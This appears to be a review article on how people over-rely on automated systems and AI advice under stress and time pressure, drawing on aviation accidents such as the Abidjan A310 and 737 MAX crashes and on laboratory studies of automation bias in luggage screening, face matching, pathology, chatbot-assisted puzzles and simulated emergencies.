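# Over-Reliance on AI under Stress and the Design of Human-in-the-Loop Systems in Safety-Critical Work

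## Human checks on automated systems and how they fail

In a human-in-the-loop system, a person must approve, supervise or be ready to override what a machine does. Drivers do this in cars that steer themselves, pilots do it with autopilots and computed warnings, and emergency dispatchers do it with software that ranks calls or recommends a response. The person is there to catch the machine's errors. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with equipment, have spent more than forty years examining how this check fails, including when people follow a machine that is wrong or overrule one that is right.

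### A false stall warning

Kenya Airways flight 431, an Airbus A310, took off from Abidjan, Ivory Coast, on the night of 30 January 2000 and headed out over the sea under a black sky. Seconds after liftoff, a false stall warning went off. An aircraft stalls when its wing meets the air at too steep an angle and loses lift, and the A310 alerts its crew with a horn and a stick shaker, which vibrates the control column. According to Flight Safety Foundation's *Improper Response to Stall Warning Cited in A310 CFIT off Ivory Coast* (2004), the first officer, who was flying, pushed the column forward. The aircraft climbed no higher than 400 feet and began to sink. Eight seconds after the warning began, an automatic voice called out 300 feet and the first officer asked what the problem was. At 19 seconds he asked for the horn to stop, and the captain switched it off. At 23 seconds the captain told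 him to go up, and two seconds later the aircraft hit the water. The crash killed 169 of the 179 people on board, according to Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Airbus A310-304 5Y-BEN, Sunday 30 January 2000*.

The airspeed, the airspeed trend and the thrust on the first officer's main display were all evidence against the stall warning. But the display does not mark the stall-warning speed until five seconds after takeoff, and the crew could not see the sea in the dark. The A310 also ranks its alarms, so the stall and overspeed warnings masked the ground-proximity warning to pull up.

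The Ivorian Commission of Inquiry did not blame the first officer simply for believing the alarm. The airline's manual required crews to treat any stall warning at low altitude as an immediate threat and to lower the nose, select maximum thrust, level the wings and check the speed brakes, all at once. He lowered the nose but left the thrust unchanged. FlightGlobal, the aviation news service, commented that the right first reaction to a false stall warning is the same as to a real one. If the crew relied too much on the warning, they did so in the twenty seconds that followed, when the speed was rising fast and neither pilot questioned the alarm.

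### Why safety cases lean on the person

A safety case is the documented argument that a system is safe enough to use. Where software can fail, the argument often includes a person who will notice the failure and recover from it. Bainbridge (1983) gave two reasons why designers keep people in such systems: automating every mode of operation may cost more than it is worth, and the public will not accept high-risk systems with no human in them.

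The Boeing 737 MAX shows how much can depend on the person checking an automated system. Its MCAS function automatically trimmed the nose down during manual flight if either of two sensors measured too steep an angle to the airflow. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) that, when Boeing assessed the danger of MCAS activating when it should not, it assumed pilots would readily recognise the unwanted movement and counter it at once, without exceptional skill. Boeing therefore rated the hazard "major", which is less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". Because the rating determines how strict the requirements are for equipment, procedures and training, this optimistic assumption about pilots led to weaker requirements.

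Boeing used a simulator to test its assumption about how pilots would react. It moved the stabiliser, the tail surface that MCAS controls, as MCAS would have moved it, but did not simulate the faulty sensor that might trigger MCAS. The test pilots therefore got none of the other alerts that such a fault produces. Crews on real flights with the fault got a stick shaker and warnings of disagreeing airspeed and altitude readings, all at once. Two of these flights, Lion Air 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines 302 in March 2019, crashed and killed 346 people. Robert Sumwalt, the NTSB's chairman, said the crews "did not react in the ways Boeing and the FAA assumed", in a statement carried by Flight Safety Foundation. Boeing had drawn its assumptions from guidance by the FAA (Federal Aviation Administration), which certifies US aircraft, and the NTSB worried that other manufacturers had done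 the same.

### The terms

The examples below are invented.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance | Following or trusting a system more than its accuracy warrants, so that its errors get through | A driver reads messages while the car steers itself on a road where its lane-keeping often fails |
| Under-reliance | Rejecting or ignoring a system that is more accurate than one's own judgement | A pilot dismisses a genuine terrain warning because he feels sure of his position |
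| Automation bias | The tendency to favour automated advice over contrary evidence | A pilot accepts the computer's fuel estimate although the gauges show less |
| Commission error | Doing something wrong on a system's advice | A driver follows the navigation into a one-way street from the wrong end |
| Omission error | Failing to act because the system gave no warning | A driver hits a stopped lorry that the collision alarm missed |
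| Complacency | Checking a system too little because it has worked well so far | A pilot stops comparing altimeters after hours of smooth autopilot flight |
| Catch rate | The share of the system's errors that the person stops | Crews spot 8 of 10 false engine-fire alarms: 80% |
| False override rate | The share of the system's correct outputs that the person overturns | Drivers brake against 5 of 100 correct lane changes: 5% |

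A human check's catch rate has to be judged together with its rate of unnecessary overrides, because a driver who overrode the car at every turn would catch every error but make the automation useless. The value of the check also depends on how often the system errs and how much harm each kind of mistake does. Both rates are hard to measure outside a laboratory. The MCAS fault occurred on three flights that the NTSB examined, and one crew stopped it. On the flight before the Lion Air crash, in the same aircraft, the captain cut power to the trim motor and the crew flew on by hand. Three flights are far too few to give a rate, and accident investigators mostly see the cases in which nobody caught the error.

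Over-reliance shows in what people do, which may not match how much they trust a system. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) take this view in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, separating reliance from trust, the willingness to be vulnerable because one expects good results. People can rely on a system they distrust, for instance to save time. Slides from a talk at the National Academies, the US scientific advisory body, describe the correlation between trust and dependence as positive but often low. Questionnaires about trust are therefore a weak substitute for watching whether people follow bad advice.

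Ibrahim and colleagues also searched 1,339 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, for cases in which people relied on an AI system without adequate checking. The number of such reports grew between 2015 and 2025 as companies deployed more AI, and they made up a sustained share of all incidents. The figures can't show how often over-reliance happens per use, because they depend on what people chose to report and on how three language models sorted the entries, with one of the researchers checking a sample.

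### From process control to the cockpit

The classic statement of the problem, Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), predates modern AI and deals mainly with chemical plants and similar process industries, with some examples from flight decks. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, observed that designers often regard human operators as unreliable and try to remove them, then leave them whatever tasks they could not work out how to automate. These tasks are an arbitrary collection, and they include the hardest one, taking over when something has gone wrong.

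Bainbridge described several ways in which automation makes it harder for an operator to take over. Manual skill fades without use, especially the timing and size of control movements, so an expert who has only watched for months may handle the plant like a beginner. Knowledge of how the process behaves fades too, because people recall best what they use often. An operator who has to take over at once also lacks a current picture of the plant and can act only on minimal information. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking control to get a feel for what the process was doing.

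Citing experiments on vigilance from 1950, Bainbridge argued that even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Operators therefore need an alarm to alert them to problems, and somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Requiring operators to keep a log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The problem is deeper when engineers install a computer because it decides better or faster than a person. The person then cannot check each decision in real time and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

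For failures that unfold within a few seconds, Bainbridge wanted a reliable automatic response instead of human control. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought the plant should not be built. For somewhat slower failures, operators could buy time with responses they had practised heavily in a simulator. Her last irony was that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training. Her paper is a short argument that draws on other people's studies. It reports no experiment of its own and does not establish how large each effect is.

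In the 1990s, psychologists studied the question in simulator experiments with pilots, which gave automation bias its name. In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley classified failures of automation use more broadly. They called over-reliance, including poor monitoring and biased decisions, "misuse", and neglect of useful automation "disuse". *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a later review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, explained both complacency and automation bias in terms of attention. They found that complacency appears when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention, so on their account it has less to do with laziness than with how busy people divide their attention.

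### Obeying a wrong command and failing to step in

A person checking an automated system can fail by acting on a wrong command or piece of advice, or by doing nothing when the system fails to act or warn. *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* (Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, 2015) compares incorrect advice with missing advice when either is the first error users meet from a system that has so far worked well. It links incorrect advice to automation bias and missing advice to complacency.

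The Abidjan accident involved both a false warning, which the first officer acted on, and the absence of a ground-proximity warning that the crew would normally have had. The 737 MAX accidents do not fit neatly into either category. The crews had to counter an automatic action while alerts were sounding, but none of the alerts identified the fault that mattered.

Someone who receives a wrong command is already paying attention to the problem and has to find a reason to doubt the command, whereas someone facing a silent failure gets no prompt and must already be looking in the right place. Teaching people to question alarms may therefore help with wrong commands but not with missing alarms. Requiring drivers to confirm each instruction before acting has the same limit, and it also takes up seconds.

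Fixing one problem can also make another worse. A more sensitive alarm misses fewer hazards but usually produces more false alarms. People may then obey the false alarms, or they may stop responding to any alarm, which researchers call the "cry wolf" effect. Bainbridge accepted that operators need alarms for rare events, even alarms on alarms, but warned in the same passage that too many flashing red lights confuse people.

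An earlier false stall warning shows a different kind of remedy. In July 1992 the crew of TWA flight 843, a Lockheed L-1011 leaving New York, felt the stick shaker just as the aircraft lifted off. The first officer believed the aircraft was stalling and handed control to the captain without proper coordination, and the captain abandoned the takeoff. The aircraft ended up on fire beside the end of the runway, but all 280 passengers survived. Investigators traced the warning to a sensor that had malfunctioned eight times before it was installed on that aircraft. The fault had triggered no warning light. In its *Safety Recommendation* (1993), the NTSB asked for crew briefings on abnormal events during takeoff and a light to show when the stall-warning circuitry itself had failed. Such a light could spare the crew from having to decide within seconds whether to believe the stick shaker.

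After the Abidjan accident, the Commission of Inquiry asked for training in recognising false stall warnings near the ground. FlightGlobal thought the idea plausible but objected that if every accident adds a training requirement, rare events will crowd out likelier ones. Meanwhile, in December 2000, Airbus revised the procedure it taught pilots to emphasise losing as little height as possible, with maximum thrust and a carefully chosen nose angle. A pilot who believes a false warning and follows that procedure should lose much less height, so the change helps even when nobody detects the error, but it doesn't help a pilot who gets no warning.

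### Four kinds of strain

People often have to catch a machine's errors under stress, a loose term for several conditions that can occur separately. Acute stress is a short-lived physical and mental response to threat, which researchers can measure through the hormone cortisol, for example. Time pressure means having less time than the task normally takes. Workload is how much a person has to attend to and do at once, relative to what they can manage. Surprise is the reaction to an event that does not match what the person expected.

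Someone sorting parcels against the clock is under time pressure but not under threat. An air traffic controller on a busy but routine afternoon has a high workload and may be quite calm. A pilot whose autopilot disconnects in quiet cruise is surprised but may have several minutes to respond. In an emergency close to the ground, time pressure, threat, high workload and surprise tend to occur together. At Abidjan, the captain exclaimed as the warning began, and the two pilots had 25 seconds to make sense of competing alarms.

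Writers on accidents often don't separate the effects of threat from those of too many alarms and too little time. FlightGlobal asked whether pilots "under stress" would have the mental capacity to recognise a false warning, but the alarms and lack of time might have overwhelmed even a calm crew. The NTSB's analysis of the MAX accidents cites research that emergencies raise workload because they are stressful and pilots seldom practise for them, and that competing alerts can exceed a person's mental resources and narrow attention. These claims are reasonable, but they don't show whether threat adds to the effects of the alarms and time pressure.

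Different sources of stress call for different designs. Extra seconds relieve time pressure but may do little for someone fixated on one alarm. Fewer alerts reduce workload, while practice with rare failures makes them less surprising. Threat may also make some people more suspicious of a machine, so the idea that stress increases obedience to faulty advice needs to be tested separately. An accident record cannot provide that test because it lacks the necessary measurements and comparisons. In the Abidjan case, nobody measured the pilots' cortisol, and no second crew received the same false warning with more time to respond.

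## Experiments on stress, time pressure and following wrong advice

In a laboratory, researchers can assign people at random to more or less strain, decide in advance when the machine will be wrong, and count how many of its errors people fail to catch. Most experiments of this kind have varied time pressure. Only one of those described here raised people's cortisol and so tested acute stress.

### How strain could make people follow a machine

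Checking a machine's advice takes deliberate effort, because a person has to recall what they know and compare the advice with it. According to the proposed mechanism, stress or haste reduces this effort, and the person falls back on a shortcut instead of reasoning. When a machine has just offered an answer, the easiest shortcut is to accept it, so wrong answers get through unchecked.

Some biological evidence links stress to less deliberate thinking. McGuire and Bernkopf (2023), in *Stress and Motivation on Reliance Decisions With Automation*, note that stress impairs the prefrontal cortex, which people need to combine information and direct attention. They cite a 2016 experiment by Margittai and colleagues in which people who took hydrocortisone, the drug form of cortisol, did worse on the Cognitive Reflection Test, which uses puzzles whose most tempting answer is wrong. Time pressure can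 have a similar effect without any hormone, because the person runs out of time to think.

It is less clear that hurried people will use the machine's answer as their shortcut, since they could just as easily go with their own first impression. Much depends on the system. Advice already on the screen takes little effort to accept, but a user who has to type a question to get it may decide there isn't time.

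If the mechanism works as described, people under strain should follow both good and bad advice more often. Their overall accuracy can then rise even as they miss more of the aid's errors. In an invented example, an aid is right in 95 of 100 cases. An operator with plenty of time catches three of its five errors but overturns ten of its correct answers, and so is right 88 times. A hurried operator catches one error and overturns two correct answers, and so is right 94 times, but misses four errors instead of two. An experiment that measures only overall accuracy therefore can't show whether time pressure causes over-reliance.

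High stakes may instead reduce over-reliance, because people who know that a mistake will do harm have a motive to check more carefully. In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, participants chose the best unmanned vehicle for each mission with help from a fallible decision aid, with more money at stake on some decisions than on others. When the stakes were high, participants rejected more of the wrong advice and used a calculator to check the aid more often, though each check cost them money. High stakes are part of most emergencies, but they are not the same as stress.

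Stress could also make it harder to learn how reliable a system is. McGuire and Bernkopf cite earlier work suggesting that stressed people are worse at noticing feedback and learning from it. If so, they would hold on to their initial beliefs, over-relying on a poor system with a good reputation and under-relying on a good system they had doubted.

Learning of this kind takes time even without added stress. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) uses "stress test" to mean a test of how people cope with bad advice, and does not put participants under stress. When the researchers lowered the AI's quality partway through, performance dropped sharply and only partly recovered. In one task, where non-experts judged art, misleading advice cut accuracy from 51% to 34%. Participants who coped better with misleading advice tended to be less accurate when the AI was right,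 so if stress makes people warier, it could raise both the catch rate and the false override rate.

### A student project on stress and obedience

Elek's *Stress-Triggered Automation Reliance* (2026), an undergraduate project at Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University, aims to test directly whether stress makes people follow faulty instructions. The planned experiment is a driving task with 24 people. A simple interface resembling a satellite navigator will give them pre-programmed instructions, a controlled share of which will be wrong. During the drive, the researchers will use conversation to create either high or low stress. They will also tell participants either that the system is based on AI or that it is autonomous. They plan to measure how often people comply, how long they hesitate, how often they respond correctly and how many errors they detect.

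The hypothesis is that people will comply more under high stress, and that the effect will be stronger when they believe the system is AI. The abstract gives no results, so the project shows only that researchers think the idea is worth testing.

Because the errors are scripted, the researchers can calculate a catch rate. The instructions stay the same under both descriptions of the system, so any difference in obedience would come from what people believe about it. Two other features would make the results hard to interpret. Talking to a driver takes up attention whether or not it is upsetting, so the conversation may raise workload more than it causes acute stress, and the abstract lists no bodily measure that could separate the two. There are also four combinations of stress and description, which leaves about six people in each group if each person experiences only one.

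### Acute stress in military volunteers

McGuire and Bernkopf measured cortisol in 80 people at the Naval Postgraduate School, 75 of them on active military duty. They randomly assigned about half to the Trier Social Stress Test, a standard procedure in which a person prepares and gives a talk and then does mental arithmetic in front of judges. The others went through a non-stressful version of the same length. In the last two saliva samples, cortisol was roughly 60% to 80% higher in the stressed group than in the control group, and the stressed group's anxiety scores had also risen.

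Participants then did 100 rounds of a task in which they predicted whether 1, 2 or 3 would come next in a sequence. In each round, they gave an answer, saw the answer of an "AI partner" and made a final choice. One partner, ALEX, was right 90% of the time and the other, SAML, 60%, but the researchers told participants at the start that both were about 90% reliable. Participants initially disagreed with their partner on 56% of rounds, and reliance meant switching to the partner's answer in those rounds.

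People relied more on ALEX than on SAML, so they had noticed the difference between the two. Stress had no significant overall effect on reliance, contrary to the prediction that it would increase it. A difference is significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than one time in twenty.

A result for the 63 men suggests the opposite, but it is a fragile subgroup finding. Everyone earned 40 cents for each correct answer, but only half of the participants knew this while they worked. Among men who didn't know, those under stress relied less on ALEX than those who were not. Stressed men who did know relied on ALEX the most, at a rate close to its real reliability. Their reliance on the two partners differed by 27 percentage points, compared with 10 points for stressed men who didn't know about the money. This fits the idea that stress makes people worse at learning how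 good a system is, and suggests that a reason to pay attention can make up for it.

Stressed participants also reported more trust in both partners, without relying on them more, so a questionnaire alone would have been misleading.

The experiment has limits as a test of over-reliance. Its measure of reliance combines switches to right answers with switches to wrong ones, so it doesn't show how often participants caught wrong advice. Participants did 40 practice rounds with the two partners before the stressor, so some of their learning took place while they were calm. The researchers deliberately gave everyone enough time because they wanted to study stress without time pressure. The stressor, a talk to unfriendly judges, was a social threat with no physical danger, unlike the fire alarm staged in an experiment with an evacuation robot.

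### Time pressure and overall accuracy

Time pressure is easier to create than acute stress, and more researchers have studied it. *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure* (Rice, Keller and colleagues, 2009) had participants find targets in a simulated drone task with an automated aid. People with less time depended on the aid more, which improved overall performance when the aid was highly reliable and worsened it when reliability was low.

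Rice and Keller published a similar finding in a journal the same year, which Tunstall and Rice (2013) summarise in *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits*. People with enough time under-relied on a highly reliable aid. They tended to ignore it and did worse than the aid would have done alone, while people in a hurry complied and equalled or beat it. In their own experiment, Tunstall and Rice found a smaller benefit when targets were easy to see. This makes sense, since a person who can find the target unaided gains little by deferring to a machine.

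A research group at the Technical University of Berlin has since had trouble reproducing the benefit. Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, asked 45 novices to look for guns and knives in X-ray images of bags, giving them either 5 or 10 seconds per image. Participants saw each bag for a fifth of a second, then it turned grey and they had to uncover it piece by piece with the mouse, so the researchers could measure how much of each image they inspected. In half of the trials, an aid that was right 85% of the time told them whether the bag held a threat.

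Participants given 5 seconds detected fewer threats than those given 10, and when a bag held no threat they uncovered less of it before answering. The aid made performance slightly worse overall, because at 85% accuracy it was not good enough to improve on novices working alone. The experiment supports the proposed mechanism, in which haste reduces checking, but checking less did not improve performance.

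The timing of advice may also matter. Rieger and Manzey (2020), in *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, ran two luggage-screening experiments in which participants had either 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect each X-ray. In one, participants saw the aid's advice before they looked at the bag, and time pressure lowered performance with or without the aid. In the other, they saw the advice after their own inspection, and time pressure lowered performance only for those without the aid. A plausible reason is that people who have already inspected the bag can weigh the advice against what they saw. Neither experiment showed the improvement under time pressure that Rice and Keller had reported, and people working with the aid mostly did worse than the aid alone.

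Rieger and Manzey (2022), in *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support*, used a simulated medical task in which participants searched an image for target letters. Time pressure again impaired people who worked without help, but not those with a highly reliable aid. Participants searched less both when they were short of time and when they had the aid, which suggests that they were accepting its advice without checking it thoroughly. This was safe here because the aid was nearly always right, but it would be much less safe with a poor one.

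In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, Tatasciore and Loft (2024) gave participants either 25 or 12 seconds to accept or reject automated advice about which unmanned vehicle to send on a mission. They also varied transparency, meaning how much information participants got about the aid and the basis for its advice. With 12 seconds, participants used the advice less accurately and felt a higher workload. Greater transparency made their use of the advice more accurate at both time limits, but it did not reduce the loss of accuracy caused by time pressure.

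### Time pressure and accepted errors

For a safety case, the question is whether time pressure lets more of the machine's errors through, which is narrower than its effect on overall accuracy. *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025) summarises Tatasciore and Loft's experiment as finding that participants detected fewer of the aid's errors when they had only 12 seconds. This is the clearest evidence of such an effect among these experiments, but others that counted accepted errors found no significant rise.

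Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, tested 129 people recruited online. Each participant saw pairs of faces for 2, 5 or 10 seconds and decided if they showed the same person. After the faces disappeared, the participant answered, saw the verdict of a simulated facial recognition system, and could then change the answer. The researchers told everyone, truthfully, that the system was right on 92.3% of trials.

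The system's advice raised average accuracy from 65% to 79%, with the largest gain when participants saw the faces for only 2 seconds. Participants changed their answers on 17.7% of trials at 2 seconds and 14.8% at 10 seconds, which the researchers describe as greater reliance. They also explain that part of the difference arose because participants made more initial mistakes at 2 seconds, so they disagreed with the system more often and had more occasions to switch.

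When the system was wrong, some people abandoned a correct answer to follow it. They did so more often under time pressure, but the increase was not significant. This is only weak evidence that time pressure does no harm, because the system made just two errors at each speed. The loss of accuracy on those trials was 44% at 2 seconds, 45% at 5 seconds and 31% at 10 seconds, which would fit the hypothesis that time pressure increases over-reliance if the pattern held up in a larger experiment. Participants who began with a guess switched to the system's wrong answer on 33% of error trials, while those who had been "definitely" sure did so on about 7%. Time pressure may therefore increase over-reliance partly by leaving people unsure of what they saw.

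The design also leaves out part of the mechanism, because participants couldn't look at the faces again after seeing the system's verdict. The time limit applied only to viewing, so they could take as long as they liked to answer, but they couldn't use that time to check the verdict against the evidence. Passport officers can look again, and Hua and colleagues cite targets of 40 to 70 seconds for processing each passenger, far longer than the 2 seconds in the experiment.

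The results with specialists look much the same. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, recruited 28 pathology experts, more than half of them with over 15 years of experience. Each expert estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, then repeated the estimates two weeks later with predictions from a real AI model. The model was accurate on about half of the images and made sizeable errors on the rest. In each round, half of the images came with a 10-second countdown.

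The researchers counted how often an expert's first estimate was on the correct side of 25%, a threshold that matters for DNA sequencing, but the expert then switched to the wrong side in agreement with the AI. This happened in 19 of 280 assessments with the countdown and 19 of 280 without it, or 7% in each condition. Because the 280 assessments include those where the AI was right, experts must have accepted more than 7% of the AI's errors.

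Time pressure did move the experts further toward the AI's estimate. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the estimate) to 1 (adopting it entirely), they averaged 0.54 with the countdown and 0.48 without it, a significant difference. More experienced experts moved less. The final estimates were also less accurate in the 19 cases with the countdown, with an average error of 28 percentage points, compared with 19 points in the 19 cases without it. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure made automation bias more severe, though no more frequent. The evidence for greater severity is weak, because the errors varied widely and a gap of that size between two sets of 19 cases could easily be due to chance.

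The pathologists made their unaided estimates two weeks earlier, so some of the changes may also have been unrelated to the AI. Pathologists sometimes give different answers when they judge the same slide twice, and ordinary variation can move an estimate near 25% across that threshold. The study had no group that repeated the task without AI.

Salatino and colleagues asked 36 cadets and officers at the Royal Military Academy in Brussels to play drone operators, who had either 4 or 15 seconds to decide whether to attack a group of enemies. On some trials an AI gave a recommendation. The researchers expected time pressure to make participants rely too much on the AI, but the only factor they report as affecting the share of attacks is the type of scenario. Participants did feel less responsible with the AI. On a scale from −100 to 100, their ratings averaged 69 with it and 75 without it, and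 they were slightly lower at 4 seconds than at 15. Feeling less responsible might lead people to check the AI's recommendations less, but the experiment does not show that it did.

### Chatbots, pay and feedback

In these experiments the advice usually appeared whether people wanted it or not, but in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) let people choose when to ask. They use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny. Their participants solved seven puzzles like those in the Cognitive Reflection Test and could consult a version of ChatGPT beside each question. Hidden instructions made it give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, so the model's own ability hardly mattered.

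In the first experiment, with 359 people, those without a chatbot answered 46% of the puzzles correctly. Those with a chatbot answered 71% correctly when it was accurate and 31% when it was faulty. People who consulted it followed its wrong answers about 80% of the time. They were also more confident than people working alone, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

The second experiment, with 485 people, added a 30-second limit for each puzzle. The limit did not make people more likely to follow the chatbot's faulty answers. Among people who consulted the chatbot, those with the limit followed faulty answers 72.3% of the time, against 74.6% for those without it. They also followed correct answers less often, at 67% against 80%. The difference between these two drops was not statistically reliable, and some of the drop for correct answers may reflect people who ran out of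 time.

Time pressure made people worse at reasoning. On puzzles without the chatbot, their accuracy fell from 47% to 33%. Combining their data, Shaw and Nave found that time pressure lowered accuracy by about 11 to 14 percentage points whether people had no chatbot, an accurate one or a faulty one. If it had worked mainly by making people follow the chatbot's advice, the drop should have been concentrated where the chatbot was wrong. Time pressure also did not make people consult the chatbot more. They opened the chat on 50% of trials with the time limit and 54% without it. Among the 170 participants who used the chatbot once or never, accuracy fell from 52% to 34% under time pressure, so they seem to have fallen back on their own first answers.

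The rate of following faulty answers overstates the chatbot's influence, because many people would have reached the same wrong answer alone. The large fall in accuracy in the first experiment, from 46% to 31%, is a better measure.

Combining incentives with feedback did reduce how often people accepted wrong answers. In a third experiment, with 450 people, half of the participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned straight away whether they had been right. They rejected 42% of the faulty answers they received, against 20% in the other group, though they still accepted more than half. They also followed correct answers slightly more often, so they had become better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious. Because the researchers changed pay and feedback together, the experiment can't show which of them caused the improvement.

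Pay alone seems to have a smaller effect. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people asked for AI advice much less often when money depended on their answers. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*, which appears to cover the same research, reports that a chatbot that was usually wrong lowered accuracy from 27% to 9%, and that accuracy with the chatbot rose to only 16% when people could earn money. Similar incentives helped stressed men tell a good AI from a poor one in McGuire and Bernkopf's experiment. None of the three studies tested incentives under both stress and time pressure, as in a cockpit emergency.

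### Does the label "AI" matter?

The Embry-Riddle abstract predicts that people under stress will trust a system more if they think it is AI, on the grounds that AI seems more human-like than ordinary automation. Testing this requires describing the same system as AI in one condition and as ordinary automation in another. None of the experiments described above did this. McGuire and Bernkopf called both of their partners AI, Hua and colleagues described a facial recognition system, and Rice and colleagues gave people a diagnostic aid. These studies also differed in task, participants and reliability, so differences in their results can't be attributed to the name.

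Researchers often measure how people use advice by how far they move from their first estimate towards it. Rosbach and colleagues report that people typically move about 30% of the way towards outside advice. They cite figures of about 45% for advice from algorithms, from a 2019 study by Logg and colleagues, and 54% for general practitioners who used AI to assess cancer risk. The pathologists moved about 51% of the way by a similar measure. These numbers suggest that people may weigh a machine's advice more heavily than a person's, although they come from different tasks and the doctors may have had good reason to value the tool. They don't show whether people treat "AI" differently from "automation".

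The label could have the opposite effect to the one the project predicts. Elek's abstract mentions that AI systems often produce hallucinations, meaning confident but incorrect outputs, and someone who knows this might trust a navigation system less if told it runs on AI. The comparison is also imperfect, because participants in the other group will hear that the system is "autonomous", which may suggest something more capable than a conventional navigator.

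### The experiments compared

Some rows give overall performance where a study's main result was not a count of accepted errors.

| Study | Strain | People | Task | Effect on accepted errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elek | Conversation while driving | 24 planned | Following scripted driving instructions | No results in the abstract |
| McGuire and Bernkopf | Social stress test | 80, mostly active-duty military | Predicting the next number in a sequence | No overall change in reliance, with right and wrong advice counted together |
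| Rice and colleagues | Less time | Simulation participants | Finding targets in a drone task | Overall performance fell with an unreliable aid and rose with a reliable one |
| Rieger and Manzey | 4.5 or 9 seconds | Laboratory participants | Screening luggage X-rays | Overall performance with the aid fell only when advice came before inspection |
| Tatasciore and Loft | 12 or 25 seconds | Simulation participants | Choosing unmanned vehicles | More errors accepted at 12 seconds, as Salatino and colleagues summarise it |
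| Hua and colleagues | Faces shown for 2, 5 or 10 seconds | 129 recruited online | Matching faces | No significant rise, with two system errors at each speed |
| Rosbach and colleagues | 10-second countdown | 28 pathology experts | Estimating tumour cells | Same frequency, 19 of 280 assessments with and without the countdown |
| Shaw and Nave | 30-second limit | 485 | Reasoning puzzles with a chatbot | No rise: 72.3% of faulty answers followed, against 74.6% without a limit |

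## Following wrong instructions in simulated emergencies

In most experiments that varied stress or time pressure, people worked on puzzles, images or numbers at a screen. Claims that people obey machines in emergencies often rest on other studies, in which researchers stage something like an emergency and a robot or chatbot gives the instructions. These studies look more like real danger, but researchers did not design them to isolate the effect of stress.

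### A robot guide in a smoke-filled building

The best-known example is *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016), which uses "overtrust" to mean something close to over-reliance. According to a Georgia Tech news release, *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?*, the researchers recruited 42 volunteers, most of them college students, without telling them the real purpose of the study. Each volunteer followed a robot labeled "Emergency Guide Robot" to a conference room, filled in a survey and read a magazine article. A hidden researcher controlled the robot, and for some volunteers it went into the wrong room first and circled there twice.

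While the volunteer sat in the conference room with the door closed, the researchers filled the hallway outside with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteer opened the door, they saw the smoke and the robot, now lit in red and pointing with its arms to an exit at the back of the building. Exit signs marked the doorway the volunteer had come in through.

All 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, although half of them had seen it lose its way minutes earlier. The sample was small, so the true rate could be well below 100%.

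The other 16 volunteers took part in variants. Some saw the robot stop on the way to the conference room, and a researcher told them it had broken down. Five of these people still followed it in the emergency, according to Computerworld. In another variant, the robot pointed to a dark room with furniture piled inside. Two people went where it pointed and two stayed beside it. Robinette said in R&D World's *Would You Trust a Robot in a Burning Building?* (2016) that 37 of the 42 followed the robot, two waited with it for more instructions, and three left by the marked exit.

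Volunteers questioned the robot only when it made obvious mistakes during the emergency. Its mistakes on the way to the conference room seem to have mattered little to them, perhaps because they saw finding a meeting room and finding a fire exit as different skills.

The main result is weaker evidence of over-reliance than it first appears. The back exit was a real exit, and the hallway the volunteers had entered through was full of smoke, so going the other way was reasonable. The study also had no comparison group that faced the same smoke without a robot, so it is unknown how many people would have gone to the back exit on their own. The dark room is a better test because the robot was plainly wrong, but only a handful of people were tested in it.

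### Random advice about whether to fire

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) gave participants in a simulated drone mission random advice from a robot. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight images in succession, each shown for about two-thirds of a second and marked with a symbol for enemy or ally. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember which symbol it had carried. After the participant answered, the robot agreed or disagreed. The participant could then change the answer before choosing whether to fire a missile.

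The robot introduced itself as fallible. To make the stakes feel real, the researchers showed participants pictures of civilians, including children, and of the devastation after a drone strike (UC Merced, *People Facing Life-or-Death Choice Put Too Much Trust in AI*, 2024).

In the first experiment, with 135 people, participants reversed their identification in 58% of the cases where the robot disagreed. In the second, with 423 people online, they did so in 67%. When the robot disagreed, accuracy fell from 72% for first answers to 54% in the first experiment, and from 65% to 41% in the second. UC Merced rounds the result to a fall from about 70% to about 50%. When the robot agreed, people kept their answer about 98% of the time, so their accuracy hardly changed. The robot disagreed in about half of the trials, so the loss across all trials was roughly half as large.

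People who changed their minds had been less sure to begin with. In the first experiment, their initial confidence averaged 49 out of 100, compared with 66 for those who kept their answer. Hua and colleagues saw the same pattern in face matching.

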